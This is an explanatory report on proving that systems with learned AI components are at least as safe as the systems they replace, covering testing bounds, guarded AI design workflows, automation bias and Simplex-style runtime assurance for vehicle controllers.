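# Formal Safety Dominance and Assurance Cases for AI in Safety-Critical Systems

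## Learned components in safety-critical systems and the claims made about them

A safety-critical system, such as an airliner's flight controls, is one whose failure can injure people or badly damage property or the environment. For most of the history of such systems, engineers specified the behaviour of each part in advance. Since the early 2010s they have also added parts, mostly neural networks, that learn their behaviour from data. They use these for tasks such as recognising pedestrians in camera images, which nobody knows how to program reliably by hand.

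A manufacturer or regulator has two ways to support a claim that such a system is safe. One is to prove a property of the system around the AI that holds whatever the AI does. The strongest such proof shows that the system is at least as safe with the AI as without it. This property is safety dominance, though the name is not settled, and it is also called "non-degradation" or being "no worse than the incumbent". The other way is to make an assurance case, or safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

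### A vehicle, an obstacle and some terms

For example, a road vehicle might have a learned controller that reads the cameras and other sensors several times a second and proposes a speed. When there is an obstacle ahead in its lane, such as a stalled truck, the vehicle stops in time if it is going slowly enough and otherwise hits the obstacle.

The controller is a *learned component*, a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as the vehicle approaching the truck too fast to brake in time. *Risk* combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is, as in one death per hundred million hours of driving. A *safety requirement* is a condition the system must meet to keep the risk tolerable, for example that the vehicle stops before it reaches any obstacle in its lane.

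No system is free of risk. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls a system safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates for that use. That level depends on the setting. People accept more risk from an aircraft on military duty than from the same aircraft carrying paying passengers, for whom the standard is very high. At the 2022 fatality risk for commercial jets, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

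*Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) describes the fixed order in which traditional safety engineering works towards such a level. Engineers first define the conditions in which the system will operate and break them down into scenarios. They identify the hazards in each scenario and estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. Then they decide what risk is acceptable, design the system to meet that limit, and check that the finished system does.

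A learned component disrupts this process at several points. A training program adjusts the network's parameters, sometimes millions of them, until the network makes few errors on a collection of recorded driving. Some errors usually remain, and even a perfect score on the recordings would guarantee nothing about a new road. The National Academies committee adds that nobody can trust a learned model on inputs unlike its training data, that current methods have trouble detecting such inputs, and that engineers cannot find the gaps by inspecting the network's internals. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, raise the more basic problem that learned models come without a specification. An engineer can check a braking routine against a document that describes what it should do, but no document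 describes, pixel by pixel, what a stalled truck looks like.

The committee also notes that an error rate of 5 percent counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while critical subsystems may need failure rates below 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The first is a rate of errors per photograph and the second a rate of subsystem failures, so they aren't quite comparable. A vehicle that misses a truck in one camera frame may well see it in the next. Still, the rates differ by a factor of more than ten million, and the committee considers that gap essentially impossible to close by statistical learning alone.

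### How many trials without a failure

The obvious way to find out whether the vehicle is safe is to test it. How much testing would be enough?

Suppose a tester puts the vehicle through *k* encounters with an obstacle and it fails in none of them. If the encounters are independent and each has the same unknown probability of failure *p*, the probability of *k* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)^*k*.

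If *p* is large, a clean run like that is unlikely. So the tester picks a small number δ, say 0.05, and asks which values of *p* would make the clean run less likely than δ. They are the values for which (1 − *p*)^*k* < δ, and rearranging gives *p* > 1 − δ^(1/*k*). The tester rules those values out and is left with the zero-failure bound:

*p* ≤ 1 − δ^(1/*k*), with confidence 1 − δ.

"Confidence" here describes the test method. If the true failure rate is above the bound, a tester who follows this method will see no failures, and so make a false claim, less than 5 times in 100. This does not mean that this particular vehicle has a 95 percent probability of being safe. Calculating that probability requires an assumption about *p* from before the test.

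Solving the formula for *k* shows that a claim needs at least ln δ / ln(1 − *p*) failure-free trials. For small *p* and 95 percent confidence, this is roughly 3/*p*, so reducing *p* by a factor of ten requires about ten times as much testing. An hour or a mile of driving can be treated as a trial.

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Failure-free testing needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0.01 per trial | 299 trials |
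| 0.001 per trial | 2,995 trials |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| 1 death per 100 million hours | about 300 million hours |
| 1 failure per billion hours | about 3 billion hours |

The mileage row comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. They applied the same formula to the 2013 US death rate for human drivers and calculated that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover the required 275 million miles, even if nobody died. Allowing for a single fatal crash raises the distance to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent, rather than only showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

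The last row is the aviation figure. Three billion hours is around 340,000 years for one vehicle. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, made a related calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The expected wait for the first failure was over a million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

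Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought that a reliability target could be meaningful even if nobody could test for it. One failure per billion hours means about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Since each aircraft carries many critical systems, that target looks quite modest. The difficulty of testing shows in IEC 61508, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, a paper from the Safety-Critical Systems Club, one part of the standard highly recommends probabilistic testing at the most demanding safety level, but in another part its drafters concede that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

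### What a clean record leaves open

Even when testers can drive enough miles, the bound holds only for the conditions in which they drove them. Bensalem and colleagues make this precise for a network that classifies inputs. The operational profile gives the probability *O*(*x*) that each input *x* occurs in actual use, and they sum *O*(*x*) over all the inputs the network misclassifies. The total is the probability of failure on a random demand, a measure that safety standards already use. It depends on the profile, so it can change even when the network does not.

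Suppose, as an invented example, that the vehicle never fails on a dry road but fails in one of every 1,000 encounters on a wet one. At a test site where one encounter in 100 is wet, it fails once in 100,000 encounters. In a city where half of them are wet, it fails once in 2,000, which is fifty times as often. Dietterich makes the more general point that learning theory's guarantees cover only inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data, and that the error can be arbitrarily large if real use concentrates where that data was sparse.

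The bound also assumes that the system under test stays the same, but developers often retrain learned components. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that repairing ordinary software can introduce a new fault of any severity, so the only way to regain confidence from testing seems to be another long run without failures. Strictly, then, each new version of the controller starts again from zero miles. A developer can argue that the old miles still count for something because the change was small, but that argument needs evidence about the change itself, which the test record doesn't contain.

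Engineers might reach the target by combining several components that can each be tested, but this depends on the components failing independently. Butler and Finelli considered three separately written programs that vote on every output. If each program fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two of them fail together about three times in a trillion runs. If the failures are not independent, and the programs run once a second, the chance of a system failure within an hour could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred. Knight and Leveson, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Neural networks trained on similar recordings of similar roads seem, if anything, more likely to fail on the same inputs.

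Road testing still has value, and the record of driverless taxis is now long enough to show what it can do. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, counted 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its vehicles were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82 percent. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06. These differences are large, and they are good statistical evidence for injuries, which are common enough to count. Deaths are much rarer, and Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to detect a significant difference in fatal crashes.

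The comparison is also retrospective. Waymo pools miles from many software versions, because splitting them up would weaken the statistics, and it excludes freeways. To decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, the company relies on a separate safety framework and safety case. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (tucson.com, 2026) reports that in May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and elsewhere to fix how its vehicles behave around construction sites. Federal data for Phoenix showed no Waymo incident connected with freeway construction, so a crash count there would not have revealed the problem.

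### Two claims about the same vehicle

If testing alone can't support the claim, the two approaches differ in how they support it. For the vehicle, a claim of the first kind might be: "Whatever speed the learned controller proposes, the vehicle stops before it reaches the obstacle if the sensors and brakes perform at least as well as stated." A claim of the second kind might be: "The vehicle is acceptably safe on these city streets at up to 30 miles per hour, because the hazard analysis, simulations, track tests, supervised driving and brake inspections together support that conclusion."

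The first claim covers every output that the controller could produce. A guard, which is a simple program without any learning, replaces any proposed speed from which the brakes could not stop the vehicle in time. The proof concerns the guard and the brakes, so it holds however well or badly the controller performs. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026), which deals with software agents rather than vehicles, ranks guarantees by how many cases each one covers. Empirical guarantees rank lowest and cover the inputs that someone tried. Distributional guarantees cover inputs from an assumed distribution, and universal guarantees cover every possible output of the AI.

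The first claim covers a wider range of outputs, but not necessarily a wider range of dangers. The vehicle it describes could still brake so sharply that the car behind runs into it, or stop across a railway line. The second claim covers such dangers, at least if the hazard analysis identified them, but no one can derive its conclusion by calculation.

Three ways of reasoning support claims like these. Deductive proof shows that a conclusion must be true if its stated assumptions are true. Statistical inference uses a sample to estimate, with a stated chance of error, how often something happens under the conditions the sample came from. Expert judgement is a qualified person's considered opinion on a matter that neither proof nor data settles, such as whether the list of hazards is complete.

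Expert judgement has a mixed record. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that expensive analyses are often wrong when they find accidents to be as improbable as the rules require, though he doesn't attribute this to wrongdoing. But even the first claim depends on expert judgement. The proof that the vehicle stops in time uses a figure for how quickly the brakes can slow it. That figure comes from measurements on a sample of brakes, and somebody has to judge that it will still hold on a wet road with worn tyres.

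## What a safety dominance property states and when it holds

Safety dominance compares a system that uses AI with a *reference system*, which is the system or process as it would run without the AI. For a vehicle with AI speed control, the reference system could be an older controller that engineers programmed by hand. The comparison also requires a named harm, such as hitting a truck, and a stated range of situations. A claim that a vehicle stops before any obstacle in its lane is not a dominance claim, because it concerns that vehicle alone.

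### Three claims in symbols

Let *S* be the set of situations in the engineers' model, for example, every combination of speed and distance from the truck. Let *B* be the set of everything the learned controller could do.

A *containment property* is a limit that the whole system respects for all of those behaviours:

for every *s* in *S* and every *b* in *B*, the limit *L*(*s*, *b*) holds.

The limit could be that the vehicle has stopped by the time it reaches the truck. Moon and Varshney prove a universal guarantee of this form for software agents, but it covers only the effects on the outside world that their model includes.

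*Situation-by-situation dominance* compares two systems in the same situation. If *H*(*s*, *b*) is the harm with the AI and *H*₀(*s*) is the harm without it, then:

for every *s* in *S* and every *b* in *B*, *H*(*s*, *b*) ≤ *H*₀(*s*).

*Dominance in probability* compares how often harm occurs over a declared population of cases, such as all the journeys that a taxi fleet makes in one city in a year:

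*P*(harm with the AI) ≤ *P*(harm without it).

Situation-by-situation dominance implies dominance in probability for any mix of the modelled situations. If the model includes wet roads, for example, dominance still holds when the vehicle moves to a rainier city. Dominance in probability alone, like a test record, can fail when the mix changes or when developers retrain the AI. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends such comparative claims where nobody can quantify absolute safety. Its example compares a system with the previous version on particular benchmarks, so the claim covers only those benchmarks.

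### From containment to dominance

If a containment property rules out a harm completely, dominance follows for that harm, because no reference system can do better than zero harm. A weaker limit might not be enough. A vehicle that sometimes hits things, but never at more than 2 metres per second, respects a limit and is still worse than a reference vehicle that never hits anything.

Even a complete ban on one harm gives no dominance for the others, such as the rear-end collisions that sharp braking can cause.

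Dominance also holds only within the engineers' model. Suppose the truck is 8 metres ahead and, in the model, the brakes slow the vehicle at 4 m/s². Ignoring reaction time, a vehicle moving at speed *v* needs *v*²/(2 × 4) metres to stop. The guard therefore permits speeds up to 8 m/s, where the stopping distance is 8 metres. The reference system approaches at 4 m/s and needs 2 metres. Neither vehicle hits the truck, so dominance holds.

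If ice on the road limits braking to 2 m/s², the vehicle with the AI needs 16 metres to stop from 8 m/s, and it crashes. The reference vehicle, travelling at 4 m/s, stops in 4 metres. The proof contains no mistake, and the AI has done nothing that the guard forbids. But the reference vehicle's lower speed gave it a safety margin that the model did not include, and the AI used up that margin by driving faster.

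The engineers could account for ice by assuming a deceleration of 2 m/s² from the start, which would make the problem rarer but not remove it. The guard would then permit about 5.7 m/s. On a surface that halves the braking again, the vehicle with the AI would once more need 16 metres to stop, while the reference vehicle would need 8.

A different guard could avoid using the braking figure by capping the vehicle's speed at whatever the reference system would choose at the same point on the road. Stopping distance rises with speed on every surface, so if both vehicles brake from the same place, the one with the AI never needs more room than the other. This gives situation-by-situation dominance for collisions with the truck, on ice or any other surface. The drawback is that the AI can only slow the vehicle down.

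Comparative proofs of this kind exist for simple vehicle models. In *Relational Differential Dynamic Logic*, Kolčák, Dubut and colleagues (2019) wanted to prove statements such as "braking earlier gives a lower collision speed". In their leading example, two cars start from rest 1 metre from a wall. One accelerates at 1 m/s² and hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s, while the other accelerates at 2 m/s² and hits it at 2 m/s.

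The second car accelerates harder at every moment, but this alone doesn't prove that it is faster when it reaches the wall, because it gets there sooner and the first car has more time to gain speed. Kolčák and colleagues solve this by stretching time for one car so that both pass each point on the road together, then comparing their speeds there. They added the rule to KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining software and physics, and used it on three vehicle models.

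Such a proof can reduce testing. If a less aggressive setting is always less dangerous, engineers need to check only the most aggressive one. However, these proofs compare two fixed models, neither of which contains a learned component. To apply the method to the vehicle, an engineer would still have to show that the guard keeps every controller output on the safer side of the comparison.

### Better on average and worse for some

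Dominance in probability allows the AI to cause harm that the reference system would have avoided, provided that it prevents at least as much harm as it causes. For example, suppose that in 1,000 encounters with an obstacle, the reference vehicle would crash 20 times and the vehicle with the AI crashes 12 times. These counts would be the same whether the AI prevented 8 of the 20 crashes and caused no new ones, or prevented all 20 and caused 12 others.

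*Counterfactual harm* (2022) separates them by defining the harm of an action as what someone loses compared with what a default action would have given them, and the benefit as what they gain. The difference between the two averages is the expected benefit minus the expected harm, which in the example is 8 minus 0 or 20 minus 12. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to systems that learn by trial and error, and points out that an action with the better average can still harm a large share of people if its effects vary enough between them.

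Nobody can observe the same encounter both with and without the AI, so the split between benefit and harm is hard to measure, but a randomised trial can compare the averages. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the MASAI trial in Sweden, which assigned about 106,000 women to either breast screening with AI support or standard reading by two radiologists. With the AI, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44 percent less reading work. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, a sign of what screening missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it.

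This is good evidence that the AI-supported process was no worse on that measure. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio is 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial doesn't exclude an increase of up to 18 percent. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It also can't show whether particular women had cancers missed that two radiologists would have caught, so it supports dominance in probability but doesn't settle whether dominance holds situation by situation.

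### Comparing a guarded AI with the process it replaces

In many engineering uses, AI writes a design or a calculation, with no vehicle to contain, and a guard decides whether engineers may use its output. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) derives when this arrangement is at least as likely to give a good result as the existing process, which Tan calls the incumbent and this report calls the reference system.

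Imagine an AI that designs mounting brackets for aircraft cabins, several thousand a year. The *requirement* is what people want from a bracket, including that a technician can reach the bolts. The guard can't check all of that, so it checks a *formal property*, such as the positions and sizes of the holes. When the guard rejects a design, the *fallback* takes over, and here that is an engineer who designs the bracket. The derivation uses five quantities:

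- *P*(*E*) is the probability that the guard admits the AI's design.
- *q* is the incumbent's error rate on the cases the guard admits, meaning how often an engineer working without the AI would have got those same brackets wrong.
- η (eta) is the share of admitted designs that violate the formal property, because the guard made a mistake.
- γ (gamma) is the share of admitted designs that satisfy the formal property but fail the requirement. The holes are right, but no spanner fits.
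- ω (omega) is the share of admitted designs that violate the formal property but meet the requirement anyway. A hole is slightly out of tolerance and the bracket works.

The probability of a good bracket with the AI has two parts, one from the designs the guard admits and one from the cases that go to the fallback. The incumbent's probability splits the same way, into the cases the guard would admit and those it would reject.

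Tan then assumes that on the rejected cases the fallback does as well as the incumbent would have done. The two rejected parts are then equal, and they cancel when one total is subtracted from the other. This leaves *P*(*E*) times the difference in success rates on the admitted cases. The incumbent's success rate there is 1 − *q*. An admitted AI design fails the requirement either because it satisfies the formal property and still fails, with probability γ, or because it violates the property and also fails, with probability η − ω. The AI's success rate is therefore 1 − γ − η + ω, and the result is:

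gain = *P*(*E*) × [*q* − η − γ + ω].

Because ω can't be negative, the process with the AI is no worse whenever *q* is at least η + γ.

The easiest quantity to get wrong is *q*. Suppose the incumbent gets 2 percent of all brackets wrong, the guard admits 80 percent of the AI's designs, η is 0.005, γ is 0.004 and ω is zero. If the admitted brackets are no easier than the rest, *q* is 0.02 and the gain is 0.8 × 0.011 = 0.0088, or 88 more good brackets in every 10,000. If the guard instead admits only the easy brackets, on which an engineer would have erred 0.5 percent of the time, *q* is 0.005 and the gain is 0.8 × (−0.004) = −0.0032, a loss of 32 good brackets in every 10,000.

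| Per 10,000 brackets | Guard admits typical cases | Guard admits easy cases |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's error rate on admitted cases | 2% | 0.5% |
| Incumbent's error rate on rejected cases | 2% | 8% |
| Bad brackets from the incumbent alone | 200 | 200 |
| Bad brackets among admitted AI designs | 72 | 72 |
| Bad brackets from the fallback | 40 | 160 |
| Total bad brackets with the AI | 112 | 232 |

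In both columns, 0.9 percent of the admitted AI designs are bad, against 2 percent for the incumbent overall. The fair comparison is with the engineers' error rate on the same easy brackets. Comparing the AI with the overall rate instead suggests that it halves the error rate, which is false in the second column. A company that no longer gives engineers the easy brackets has no direct record of how they would do on them.

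### What a sound check removes

Some guards can make η zero. A deterministic check is *sound* if it accepts only designs that satisfy the formal property. With a sound check, no admitted design violates the property, so η and ω are both zero and the gain becomes *P*(*E*) × (*q* − γ). The AI's reliability no longer appears in this expression. An unreliable AI makes the guard reject more often, which takes more time and shrinks any benefit, but it does not cause the guard to admit designs that violate the property.

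Where no such check exists, a statistical guard can admit designs that score above some threshold. By the zero-failure bound, it takes 598 consecutive admitted designs without a violation to show with 95 percent confidence that η is at most 0.005. That evidence applies only to the version of the AI and the population of brackets tested.

Neither kind of guard reduces γ, because both work with the formal property and γ is the part of the requirement that the property misses. The framework's strongest result is that if γ were zero and the check sound, the AI could not make the process worse, however often the incumbent errs. But Tan says that approving a formal property does not prove that it captures the requirement. When the requirement is written in ordinary language, there is generally no way to prove this. When the requirement is already formal, as with a published data format, γ may fall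 to zero.

The result also holds only if the requirement has a yes-or-no answer and the cases recur, so that the probabilities are meaningful. It covers only one unit of work. If a later step depends on the bracket's weight, the formula doesn't show whether the whole design process has improved.

### The wing-spar study

Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of a 2.4-metre aluminium segment of wing spar, the main beam inside a wing. He divided the work into 17 units. One used an AI-written program behind a deterministic guard, and six used established software with no AI. In four, a person accepted or rejected AI drafts, and in the other six, a person made the decision with AI advice.

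The guarded unit was the program that draws the spar's geometry. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote it without access to the guard's code or an existing correct program. The guard ran the program, read the resulting geometry in a separate process and made 23 checks, most to within a millionth of a metre. The program passed all 23 on the first attempt.

The evidence that the guard is sound came from testing and code review, not a proof. Tan tested the guard beforehand on 15 deliberately corrupted versions of a correct program, including one with a hole shifted by a millimetre, and it rejected them all.

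The highest stress that counted in the flange, the flat top and bottom of the spar, was 246.5 megapascals, about half of the 469 allowed. But the rules Tan had fixed in advance also required this figure to change by no more than 5 percent between the two most detailed versions of the computer model, and it changed by 25.9 percent. The software therefore passed none of the four stress criteria and sent them all for engineering judgement.

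The cause was a flaw in the formal rule. The rule allowed for a misleading stress peak where the spar is clamped, but the peak that mattered appeared at the other end, where the load enters. Nobody foresaw this when approving the rule. In this case, the flaw prevented a pass. γ measures the opposite error, in which a flawed rule lets a bad result through.

The study shows that an engineer can apply the framework to real work, but not that the work was safer as a result. Tan wrote the framework, approved the criteria, reviewed the guard's code and made the engineering judgements himself. One program passing once is little evidence of how often the AI's programs pass, and the fallback never ran. Tan also acknowledges that the comparison with the incumbent does not apply, because a single spar is not a recurring population. The study contains no measured value of *q* or γ.

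### When people are the fallback

The assumption that the fallback performs as well as the incumbent is easiest to defend when both are the same software. In most engineering work the fallback is a person, who may work differently after an AI has attempted the task.

If the fallback's error rate on the rejected cases is higher than the incumbent's by *d*, the gain falls by *d* times the share of cases rejected. In the first bracket example, the gain was 0.0088 and the guard rejected 20 percent of cases, so raising the fallback's error rate on those cases by 4.4 percentage points, from 2 percent to 6.4 percent, would cancel the gain.

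In *selective prediction*, an AI withholds its answer on cases where it might mislead and asks a person to decide alone, much as a guard sends a case to a human fallback. Researchers have often evaluated it by collecting people's unaided decisions and assuming they would decide the same way after the AI abstained. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested that assumption on clinicians reading written cases. Withholding predictions reduced some of the damage from inaccurate ones, but clinicians who knew the AI had abstained made significantly more false negative errors, in which they missed something that was there.

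*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found, by contrast, that people classifying images did better when told that the AI had deferred to them and worse when shown its prediction. These effects probably won't carry over to other tasks or levels of expertise, according to the paper. The two experiments had different results on whether it helps to tell people that the AI abstained, but in both, people performed differently from how they had alone.

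A larger body of research concerns *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs and discounting information that contradicts them. This bias threatens dominance most directly when a person acts as the guard and has to catch the AI's mistakes. The report describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so took extra effort.

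Expertise helps people avoid following wrong AI advice, though how much is uncertain. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with members of the public on easy identification tasks. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their own work, while many of the other nine used paid online workers with little reason to take care.

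Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When it suggested the wrong category, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced readers and from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced. The AI was simulated and gave wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a real product would, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but weak evidence of how often this happens in a clinic.

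The fallback could also get worse over time if people lose skill by relying on the AI. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who looked for adenomas, a type of growth in the bowel. In procedures without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before their clinics introduced an AI detector and in 22.4 percent afterwards. A drop of that size among rejected cases would more than cancel the gain in the bracket example. But the study compared only the three months before with the three months after, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop.

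A later trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used an AI detector. The experienced endoscopists found growths of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of patients before using the detector and 27.2 percent afterwards. This is evidence against a large, general loss of skill, but with only six experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points.

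Adding an AI can also make people's work safer, for instance by catching what a tired engineer overlooked. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that evaluators should therefore measure how much safer the people and AI are together, including how people respond to the AI, instead of scoring the AI by itself. For a guarded process, that would mean measuring the fallback's error rate on rejected cases while the AI is in use.

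### AI drafts of a hazard analysis

The same problem arises earlier in the process, when engineers use AI to list the hazards that a guard or a safety case will later have to address. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that an AI draft can narrow what its reviewers think of, and calls this narrowing the competence shadow. He models it with four effects:

- The draft's categories make some hazards harder to think of, leaving 80 percent within reach.
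- Checking the draft takes up most of the engineers' effort, leaving 30 percent for independent search.
- Engineers doubt findings that the AI did not share, and keep 70 percent of them.
- Managers see how fast the AI works and shorten the schedule, leaving 60 percent of the time.

Multiplied together, these leave the reviewer with a fraction *r* of about 0.10 of their normal ability to find what the AI missed. If the AI finds a share *a* of all hazards and an engineer working alone finds a share *h*, the expected share found by an AI draft and one reviewer is *a* + (1 − *a*)*rh*. With *a* = 0.65 and *h* = 0.85, this is 0.68, well below the 0.85 that the engineer would have found alone. The review does not reduce quality if

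*a* ≥ *h*(1 − *r*) / (1 − *rh*).

With the same values, the AI would have to find at least 84 percent of the hazards by itself. (Siddique prints the threshold as 0.74, but his formula gives 0.84.) So when the shadow is strong, the AI has to be nearly as good as the engineer at finding hazards.

Siddique compares this arrangement with three others:

| Arrangement | Expected share of hazards found |
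|---|---|
| One engineer without AI | 85% |
| AI writes a draft and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Three engineers and the AI work separately, then combine results | 88% |
| Engineers do the analysis and the AI only formats and cross-references | 84% |
| An engineer finishes an analysis, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% |

These percentages are illustrative, since Siddique chose plausible inputs that nobody has measured in safety engineering. The 88 percent figure also compares three engineers with a baseline of one, so it doesn't isolate what the AI adds. Siddique concludes that for most safety analysis today, an AI draft followed by review is likely to reduce quality. The test results he cites are mostly from 2025 or earlier, and several measure how much of the AI's output was valid rather than what share of all hazards it found. That share is hard to measure because, as Siddique points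 out, nobody can confirm before deployment that a list of hazards is complete. Engineers might estimate it on older systems, where accidents have since shown what the original analysis missed.

A company can control the order of work without knowing any of these numbers. Tan suggests that a human fallback should reach a judgement before seeing the AI's rejected design, or never see it, though he treats this as evidence for the fallback assumption, not proof of it. Siddique's arrangement, in which the engineer goes first, follows the same principle, but its advantage depends on giving the engineer enough time. His definition allows for time pressure on that first analysis, but the formula behind the 90 percent leaves it out. If a shorter schedule cut the engineer's own share by 15 percent, from 0.85 to about 0.72, the total would be 81 percent, less than the 85 percent the engineer would have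 found alone with the full schedule.

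## Containing a learned controller with a verified backup

*Runtime assurance* means monitoring an untrusted component while it operates and overriding it when necessary. An engineer can redo a rejected bracket design later, but a vehicle approaching a truck must replace a bad command within a fraction of a second. Its fallback therefore has to be another controller, one simple enough for engineers to verify.

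The untrusted component can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level, and pulled up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the desert. The system's designers did not have to predict why a pilot might stop flying.

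Control engineers likewise argue that if a simple, verified controller can always recover the system, nobody has to trust the AI or understand its mistakes. The proof covers only the monitor and the backup, so it gets no harder as the AI grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat it after retraining. Still, Hobbs and colleagues intend runtime assurance to add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not to replace it.

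### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. At each decision it works as follows:

1. The untrusted controller, here the AI, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the system would reach by the next decision if it carried out the command.
3. If the verified backup could recover from that state, a switch passes the command on unchanged.
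4. Otherwise, the switch sends the backup's command instead.

The monitor and switch together are the guard, and the backup is the fallback. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the rule in one line, which in simplified notation is:

command sent = the AI's command if the predicted state is in *R*, and the backup's command otherwise.

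The *recoverable set* *R* contains the states from which the backup can keep the system safe. It is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet even though no controller can prevent the crash.

*R* must contain no state in which the harm has already happened, and a system that starts in *R* under the backup's control must stay there. Engineers call a set with the second property *forward invariant*.

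For simple systems, engineers can describe *R* with a formula. For others, the monitor can simulate the backup from the predicted state and check that it safely reaches a known safe condition. For a car, that condition might be standing still in a safe place; for an aeroplane, which can't stop in mid-air, it might be circling well clear of obstacles. A longer simulation lets the monitor accept more states but gives small errors more time to grow.

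The safety argument is by induction. Suppose the system is in *R* at one decision. The switch passes the AI's command only if the system will still be in *R* at the next decision. If the switch uses the backup instead, the system stays in *R* because *R* is forward invariant under the backup. The same reasoning applies at each later decision, so a system that starts in *R* is in *R* at every decision, whatever the AI proposes. If the system also cannot become unsafe between decisions, this is a containment property.

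*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and robots that use foundation models, which are large networks trained for many purposes.

### The switching rule for the vehicle

Suppose the vehicle is travelling towards the stalled truck at 6 m/s and the monitor decides every half second. The AI can accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², and the backup brakes at 4 m/s². From speed *v*, the backup needs *v*²/8 metres to stop, so *R* contains every state in which the gap to the truck is larger than that. At 6 m/s, the backup needs 4.5 metres.

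The monitor can't wait until the gap has shrunk to 4.5 metres, because after it admits a command it has no chance to intervene for half a second. In the worst case, the AI accelerates for that whole time:

- The vehicle covers 6 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 3.25 metres.
- Its speed rises to 7 m/s.
- The backup then needs 7² / (2 × 4) = 6.125 metres to stop.

The switch therefore allows the AI's command only if the gap exceeds 3.25 + 6.125 = 9.375 metres.

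If the gap is 10 metres and the AI accelerates as hard as it can, the vehicle is moving at 7 m/s half a second later, with 6.75 metres left. The rule requires 11.75 metres at that speed, so the backup takes over and stops the vehicle 0.625 metres from the truck. Nothing worse can happen between decisions, because the spare distance (the gap minus the braking distance) only shrinks while the AI is in control and stays constant while the backup brakes.

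Because the monitor assumes the worst-case command, it takes control from the AI at 9.375 metres, although the backup could still recover at 4.5 metres. Engineers can narrow this gap by having the monitor use the AI's actual command instead. If the AI proposes a steady 6 m/s, the vehicle needs only 3 + 4.5 = 7.5 metres. The monitor could also decide more often. With a decision every twentieth of a second, even the worst-case rule requires only about 4.95 metres.

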